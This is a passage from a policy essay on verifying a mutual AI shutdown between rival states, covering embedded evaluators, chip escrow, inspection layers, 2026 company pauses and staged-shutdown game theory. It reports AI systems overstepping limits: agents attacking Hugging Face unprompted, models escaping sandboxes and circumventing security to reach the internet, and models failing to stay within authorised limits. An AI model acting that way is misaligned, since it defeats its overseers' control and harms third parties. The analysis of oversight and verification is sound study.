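A power meter can show that chips are off, but not why. Evaluators who work alongside a company's employees may learn whether its managers have cancelled a project, moved it elsewhere or only paused it until a spare part arrives.

They also make a secret harder to keep. Suppose 200 employees know about a hidden training run, and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to an evaluator within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 87 percent. In a secret military programme, loyalty and the threat of prison might lower each person's chance to 0.1 percent, and the chance that someone talks would then be about 18 percent.

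*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares the arrangement to the regulators who sometimes work inside banks, and calls it the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Evaluators need a lot of freedom for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and let evaluators say openly what they were unable to see. To confirm a shutdown, evaluators would also need a list of every chip the company owns or rents and a record of what each one is doing.

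A rival's trust in an evaluation also depends on who employs the evaluators and who chose them. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Officials in Beijing would have even more reason to doubt an American organisation picked by an American company.

### Chips as a deposit

Escrow means leaving a deposit with a third party. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country the owner does not control. Chips have an advantage over money because they are likely to become more valuable as AI does, and because a state that loses them by breaking its promise has less computing power with which to exploit the breach.

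Suppose two rivals agree to stop training new models. Each has 100 units of computing capacity and keeps 40 of them with a custodian in a third country, where it can use them remotely for permitted work. One rival secretly restarts training with its 60 units at home. When the custodian finds out, it disables the cheat's other 40 units, and the honest rival restarts training with all 100 of its units.

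If the cheat went undetected for four months, it would have done 240 unit-months of work. The honest rival would then gain on it by 40 units a month and catch up after six months. Quick detection is therefore as important as a large deposit, because the deposit would protect the honest rival only if four months of secret work and a lead lasting six more months were not enough to give the cheat a decisive advantage.

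Several of Patell and Guest's other escrow ideas would suit a shutdown. The custodian could hold the deposit until a fixed time after AI reached some agreed level, which would give the weaker side time to negotiate or catch up. The deposit could grow with the owner's economy, or include things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. If the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach, an aggressor would have to strike the custodian and the rival at the same time.

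They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. China would face the further obstacle that, if Chinese companies could still use American-designed chips in a foreign data centre, the deposit would look much like the remote access that the American rule of November 2026 restricts.

### What inspectors can confirm now

All three acts depend on checks that are still at different stages of development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covered methods including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and inspections. It also listed work still to be done, including exercises in which experts try to evade the checks, and tamper-proof monitoring hardware that protects secrets.

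*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, arranges the possible methods in six layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips' surroundings, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Some of the technical methods work as follows:

- **Network taps** record the data passing between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so their traffic can look different from that of other work.
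- **Partial re-execution** lets inspectors repeat a random sample of the recorded work on equipment they trust and check that the results match. If 1 percent of the record is false and they repeat 300 pieces of it, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece.
- **Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing the chips are doing.

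Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance in these ways, but that many of the tools still had to be built or thoroughly tested. Testing a company's public products cannot replace these checks, because the company may use a stronger system only internally.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper assumes committed support from important decision-makers, so it shows only what governments could do if they were willing. It also uses limits on training compute as a substitute for measuring danger directly, because the science of AI safety is not advanced enough for that.

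A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a promise to run only harmless AI. An inspector can use a meter and a seal to confirm that every chip at a known site is off. Checking that the site runs only harmless AI requires examining the work itself, which the owner will want to keep secret.

Undeclared computing capacity is the largest gap in every version. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The missing 20,000 would outnumber the roughly 16,000 H100s Meta reported using to train its largest model of 2024. The chips might be hidden, but they might also be broken, smuggled abroad or poorly recorded, so the shortfall wouldn't prove that anyone was cheating.

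The possibility of a hidden data centre makes passing an inspection much weaker evidence that a state is willing to switch off its AI. Suppose every willing state would pass, while each of the six layers would catch a racing state half the time, independently of the others. A racing state would then pass one time in 64, so a willing state would be 64 times as likely to pass, a likelihood ratio of 64. If there were also a 30 percent chance that the racing state had a data centre that none of the layers covered, it would pass about 31 percent of the time. The ratio would fall to 3.2, too low to persuade a government that began with 10 percent trust and needed 30 percent. If that government needed 79 percent, it would have to put the chance of a hidden data centre below about 1.4 percent.

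Whistleblowers and intelligence services may be the best way to find such a site, because they don't need an address to start from. But even they could not prove that no such site exists, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues on the difficulty of verifying negative claims about AI. They also point out that, even with known systems, anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspector who approved a model therefore couldn't be sure that it was still unchanged hours later.

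### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, AI companies voluntarily halted some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company moved resources to safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

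OpenAI went further in September, after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models and later said that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. In a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said the pause also covered running its most capable models with access to tools. The pause came closer to switching off AI than any other company action that year, since it affected finished models as well as training.

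A company that wanted to win would probably have paused too, because a model that attacks other companies exposes its owner to lawsuits and regulation, and a developer that cannot control its model may not be able to sell it. If 95 percent of companies willing to switch their AI off and 80 percent of racing companies would pause after such an incident, the pause has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

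Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is even weaker evidence that a company is ready to switch its AI off. The company can still use the model in its own research, and even a company set on winning would hesitate to sell an unreliable product.

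Anthropic also halted some training, but it was not clearly responding to OpenAI's restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, after its own agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet. The two companies had the same problem and might have taken the same precaution without any wish to reassure each other.

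### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. This delay is more interesting than the previous one because he said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

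UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company also trained sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. However, smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

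Nobody outside the company can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic was the only source for both the original date and the new one. It accepted that there had been some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its IPO filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The post also noted that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so the delay had not affected the products it was selling.

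A racing company would also have had reasons to do some of this. Better protection against theft preserves a lead, and a company that had just joined the stock market might want to look responsible. It is harder to explain why a racing company would move so many people away from making models more capable. Suppose 60 percent of willing companies and 30 percent of racing ones would have accepted such a delay without an incident. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and an observer who had put the chance that Anthropic was willing to stop at 10 percent would raise it to about 18 percent.

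The delay signals caution, but the essay that announced it lowers the estimate of Anthropic's readiness to switch its AI off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't.

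The first of Amodei's reasons would disappear if authoritarian states stopped too, but the other two would not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recognized that this matters in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. A clear answer, unlike a six-week delay, would show which of the two rankings Amodei holds.

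OpenAI responded the same day with its own essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before it crossed each new level. They also wanted common standards, so that a company that spent more time on safety would not fall behind. A company willing to stop would want that protection first, but so would a racing company that had just paused and wanted its competitors to lose time as well. The coverage of the two essays describes no new halt at OpenAI.

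### The letter and the offer of evaluators

Before these essays, a public letter had called on developers to prepare to "pace the frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a call to prepare for possible pacing, so supporting it did not commit anyone to stopping. Even a company that wanted to win could have welcomed it. The letter may still have influenced the debate. In September, Amodei linked to its website and used its phrase for his own three-step plan, although he explained that pacing did not mean halting training.

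The year's clearest attempt at reassurance was part of that plan. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for anyone else to do so, and Altman promised to match the offer. Unlike with the pauses, one company made a move and its rival changed course in response.

Anthropic began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Reuters, six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could demand narrow redactions, which METR could publicly question. Other evaluators had less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers needed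 Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people would spend four months looking for signs that models tried to undermine their own safeguards. The six could tell the public about the limits on their work.

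Those limits are considerable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who had not been approved in advance contacted Apollo's team, the team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

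A racing company could accept OpenAI's terms more easily than the original promise, because evaluators would be most likely to discover a hidden plan in private conversations and internal messages. But a willing company might ask for the same limits to protect its trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks that protecting trade secrets is why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything that employees can see. The tension between openness and secrecy that *Decoding Intentions* described has therefore weakened the signal even between two companies in the same country.

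Both companies also had other reasons to let evaluators in. They had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included outside assessments, and OpenAI was facing the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei writes that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit talented people, and that competitors copy those practices once candidates mention them. This helps explain why OpenAI matched the offer so quickly, but it also means a company with no interest in stopping could have gained by making such an offer.

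The evaluators have produced some information that a company in a race might have preferred to keep quiet. NPR reported that a recent assessment of how much Anthropic used AI to speed up its own research had raised concern and led to calls for new regulation. But the evaluators have so far studied how models behave and how well companies control them. Nobody has asked them to verify that every chip is idle, and they have no access to government or military systems, so a foreign government could not rely on them to confirm that the United States had switched its AI off.

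## What should a rival do when it cannot tell whether the other would exploit a shutdown?

Even after using every available inspection, a government will still have some doubt about whether its rival would exploit a shutdown, so it has to risk one of two mistakes. It might shut down while the rival keeps racing and pulls ahead, or it might continue when the rival is willing to stop, and miss a shutdown that both sides wanted.

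If a government shuts down its AI and its rival exploits this, the government and its voters will find out. If it keeps its AI running when its rival was willing to shut down too, it may never learn of its mistake, because the rival will see it continuing, keep its own systems on, and behave just as a rival intent on racing would. Leaders therefore have a political reason to risk the second mistake even when it is the more dangerous one.

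### How much trust is enough

The trust threshold worked out earlier equals E / (E + M), where E is the harm from being exploited and M is the harm from missing a joint shutdown.

With M fixed at 1, the threshold rises with E:

| Harm from being exploited (E) | Trust needed before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 99 | 99% |

Nuclear weapons may keep E low. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or defend itself perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off networks. If he is right, a nuclear power that stopped alone could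 fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion.

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are about to become useless will behave as if E were 99.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. In one of their tables, each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer better in every case. But it is still better if the rival races, and equally good if the rival holds back. A state therefore gains nothing by holding back, even if it is certain that its rival will too, and it loses if it is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to agreements, checks and penalties to change those incentives, since trust alone could not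 change them.

### The case for assuming the worst

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives the offensive realists' reasons for assuming the worst in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). States have weapons that can hurt each other, and no leader can know what another state will want in the future. A state under attack also has no higher authority to call for help, which he calls the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. He concludes that states have to fear each other and are safest when they become very powerful.

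Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, rejects all the evidence that a government might use to judge its rival. Only a handful of people know a state's real plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them. A state that wants only security may still decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals and faces the same conditions at home and abroad. Even a government that knew its rival's present intentions perfectly would not know its future ones.

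These arguments matter especially for an AI shutdown, which might have to last for decades. If a rival could gain permanent dominance by breaking the shutdown once, E is enormous, and even a small chance of betrayal is too much.

But Mearsheimer himself does not always base policy on the worst case. When interviewers asked whether uncertainty about the future had justified attacking Iraq before it could build nuclear weapons, he answered that he had compared the harms and benefits and found containment far better than war, even if it meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons. He also said that adversaries can cooperate, and mentioned Cold War arms control agreements. His position is therefore compatible with a shutdown if the harm from betrayal would be small enough to bear.

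### Why continuing can be the greater risk

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, among the best-known defenders of reassurance, took part in a published exchange with Rosato (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2016, *Correspondence*). Glaser had argued in the 1990s that cooperation can be a form of self-help because competing is also risky. A state that competes might lose, or might frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous.

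An AI race carries the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of being dominated. Consider a government that regards the two outcomes as equally ruinous and wants only to make ruin less likely. The government and its rival are evenly matched, and a race carries the 15 percent risk of catastrophe used earlier. If the government continues, the rival will see this and continue too. The winner then has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and the rival wins and keeps control in half of the remaining cases, so the total risk of ruin is 57.5 percent.

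A government that stops faces ruin only if its rival exploits the shutdown. It should therefore stop as long as it puts the chance of that below 57.5 percent, its risk of ruin if it continues. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning would face only a 23.5 percent risk by continuing, so it would have to be much more confident that its rival would not exploit a shutdown. Either choice can end in ruin, so planning for the worst case does not settle the matter and the government has to compare the probabilities.

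Defenders of reassurance think a rival's actions help to reveal its intentions, as in Kydd's model of costly first steps. Mearsheimer told interviewers that his theory would suffer "a mortal blow" if states could communicate their intentions, but he did not accept Gorbachev's arms cuts as an example. He thought the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed, and that it had not learned what Gorbachev wanted.

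The disagreement about Gorbachev matters less for a shutdown than it may seem, because a rival that has really switched off its AI is less dangerous while its systems stay off, whatever it intends. Its intentions still matter because it can switch the systems back on.

Mearsheimer also objects that Glaser's theory describes how states ought to behave but does not explain how they do behave. A government deciding whether to stop wants advice, but it also has to predict whether its rival will follow the same advice.

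### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A third approach tries to avoid relying on trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one state dominance or escape its control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

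One proposed series of escalating actions begins with spying on AI developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. A state could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that physically attack the building. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without good verification, each side would also fear that the other was working in secret, and so would continue its own work. The threat of sabotage requires neither goodwill nor a long negotiation, because each state only has to believe that its rival could and would wreck a dangerous project.

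The threat could also make a shutdown easier. If a state that stopped could still disable a rival's secret project, it would have less to fear from exploitation. Lowering E from 4 to 1 in the earlier table would reduce the trust it needed from 80 to 50 percent. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat as leverage to obtain inspections, and mentions off-switches controlled jointly by several states. But the proposal would let ordinary AI services continue, so it would prevent some new training but leave most existing systems running.

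The main objection is that preparing to sabotage a rival may worsen the spiral that Jervis described. To be ready, a state must get into its rival's networks in peacetime. If the rival finds the intruders, it cannot tell whether they came to stop a dangerous project or to cripple a competitor. It may then hide or fortify its data centres, which makes it look more determined to win and its promises harder to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresee part of this problem and want states to agree not to fortify data centres.

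Secrecy adds to the danger. Training runs sometimes fail unpredictably, and *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as an advantage because it helps hide sabotage. But a government that knows this may blame an ordinary failure on its rival. Mueller observes that a state has trouble deterring covert attacks by threatening punishment, because it may not know whom to punish.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but see several ways it could fail. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, missiles would be the only remaining threat. A government might fire them at the wrong data centre because it thought a rival had hidden a training run there. They also expect deterrence to delay AI rather than stop it permanently, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without the huge sites that are easiest to attack.

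Deterrence might also speed up the race. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the first state to deploy AGI takes everything, each state has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. A state that expected sabotage to succeed would have less reason to rush, so the risk depends heavily on how reliably saboteurs could find and disable a project. Like inspectors, they would have difficulty finding a secret data centre.

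### When a convincing signal leaves the sender exposed

A willing state could instead try to remove its rival's doubt. But Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that the actions that best show a state's peaceful motives often make it more vulnerable to attack. He illustrated this with the naval race between Britain and Germany and the arms cuts of Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

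Montgomery concluded that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. Earlier scholars had expected reassurance to be easiest when observers can tell the weapons apart and defence has the advantage. Montgomery argued that even aggressive states will buy defensive weapons if defence has the advantage, so owning them reveals little, and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out.

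The state in the earlier example, with ten data centres and some spare capacity, faces this problem. It could close two without reducing its output, but that would prove very little. Closing eight would be far more convincing, but would leave it with a quarter of its former output if the rival carried on.

AI does not clearly meet Montgomery's condition, since it is often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because training it would probably require the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian uses of AI. That would change if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

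States might also be able to make military AI look different from civilian AI themselves. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards for this, using special hardware, verifiable watermarks and particular safety protocols. If these standards worked, a state could visibly shut down its most threatening systems and keep the rest. But a racing state would have a strong reason to disguise military work as civilian.

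### Should a government reward every pause?

If a government answers every pause by its rival with one of its own, it faces the trade-off described in *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*. Generous rewards bring more cooperation, but that cooperation is less informative about the rival's intentions.

To see the size of the trade-off, take a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to be willing or racing, and compare two policies using invented numbers:

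| | Reward every pause | Reward only some pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Willing rivals that pause | 95% | 70% |
| Racing rivals that pause | 85% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a pause | 90% | 45% |
| Trust after seeing a pause | 53% | 78% |

Under the generous policy, the government gets twice as many pauses but learns almost nothing about its rival. This policy is better if the pauses themselves are valuable, for example because they interrupt a training run that might go out of control. The stricter policy is better if the government will soon have to make a decision it cannot easily undo. A government could also combine the two by answering small pauses with equally small ones and making large concessions only in response to acts that a racing rival would be reluctant to copy.

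### A shutdown in five steps

Two rivals can also reduce how much each has to risk at once, as Osgood proposed for the nuclear arms race. A staged shutdown might work as follows:

1. Both states declare all their AI chips and divide them into five parts that matter equally to the race.
2. They each close one part at the same time.
3. Inspectors spend a month confirming that the chips are off.
4. If both parts are off, the states close the next part. If only one state has complied, it can reopen the part it has just closed.

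If stopping everything at once would do a state 4 units of harm if the rival exploited it and 1 unit of good if the rival stopped too, the state would need to be at least 80 percent sure that the rival would stop. If the shutdown were split into five steps, with the harm and the good spread evenly, each step would risk 0.8 units of harm to gain 0.2 units of good.

Suppose the state begins with only 50 percent trust. At each step, 95 percent of willing rivals comply and the rest fail to do so for other reasons. Racing rivals dislike losing ground, so only 60 percent of those still taking part comply at each of the first four steps, and none comply at the fifth.

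| Step | Trust that the rival is willing, before the step | Chance that the rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 61% | 81% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 86% | 82% |

Taken alone, the first step has a small expected loss, since the chance of compliance is just under 80 percent. It is still worth taking because it lets the state take the later steps with better information. Over the whole process, the state can expect to gain about 0.07, compared with an expected loss of about 1.6 if it stopped everything at once with the same 50 percent trust. Katzke and Futerman similarly think verification could provide enough trust to begin an agreement, which would then build more trust as both sides keep it.

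Because a state never risks more than one step at a time, the plan limits the damage from any betrayal inspectors catch, but not from chips the rival never declared.

It also fails if the last step carries most of the risk. Suppose each of the first four steps closes only minor systems, risking 0.1 to gain 0.025, and the fifth closes the main training sites, risking 3.6 to gain 0.9. The last step then needs 80 percent trust, just as stopping everything at once did. The earlier steps provide little evidence, because a racing rival would give up a few minor systems to reach the point where it could gain the most from betrayal. A state that began with 50 percent trust would still have about 50 percent, and would refuse to take the last step.

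Closing the most important sites early would help, but hidden chips can still make the end of a shutdown dangerous. If each state declares 100 units of computing capacity and one hides another 5, the cheat starts with 105 units against 100. It has 25 against 20 when each state has 20 declared units left, and 5 against nothing when both have closed all their declared capacity. The states could settle for a deep reduction instead of a complete shutdown, each keeping a small reserve running under inspection so that a few hidden chips would matter less.

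A rival that misses a step in the shutdown isn't always cheating. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists several other sources of uncertainty, including poor intelligence and problems of interpretation and control. A company might ignore its government's order, or an inspector might misread a meter. The two states should agree in advance how long each has to explain or correct a failure before the other reopens anything it has shut down. A longer period prevents more false alarms but gives a cheat more time.

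### A third developer who does not stop

Two rivals who trust each other completely may still be unable to switch everything off if a third state or company keeps its AI running. That AI could escape control or make its owner dominant, so a joint shutdown would be worth less to both rivals, and M would shrink. The trust threshold would then rise even though neither rival had become more suspicious of the other.

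If the third developer is far behind, the two rivals can still make large cuts. Two states with 100 units each could cut to 40 each and remain well ahead of a developer with 20. They would have to watch its progress closely and could not safely go much lower unless it stopped too.

Together, the two rivals might be able to hold back a third developer. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping chips from terrorists and other rogue actors through export licences, inspections and chips that stop working if moved to an unauthorised country. The same measures could slow a developer that depends on imported chips, but would do little against one that makes its own or already has enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcing an agreement, though they see few concrete proposals that are strong enough.

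The third developer may also be an ally of one of the rivals. A racing state could close its own data centres as promised but quietly move its researchers and model weights to that ally. Each step would therefore have to cover work that either side paid for or directed abroad, as well as the chips on its own territory.

### A new government halfway through

A shutdown that takes months or years can run into the type shift problem described earlier, because a new government may want something different. Suppose a state has 80 percent trust in its rival's government before the fourth step, but an election has an even chance of replacing that government with one it would trust only 50 percent. Its trust in whichever government holds power after the election is then 65 percent.

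The two sides could pause further shutdowns when a new government takes office. Everything already closed would stay closed under inspection, but neither side would take the next step until the new leaders had reviewed the agreement and completed a small step of their own. If the new government refused, the other side would have lost time and perhaps one step. It would be in far more danger if it had closed its last data centres the week before the election.

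Even without an election, leaders may change their minds when technology or the balance of power shifts. Inspectors therefore need to stay after the last step, and each state needs to keep the ability to restart for as long as the other has it.
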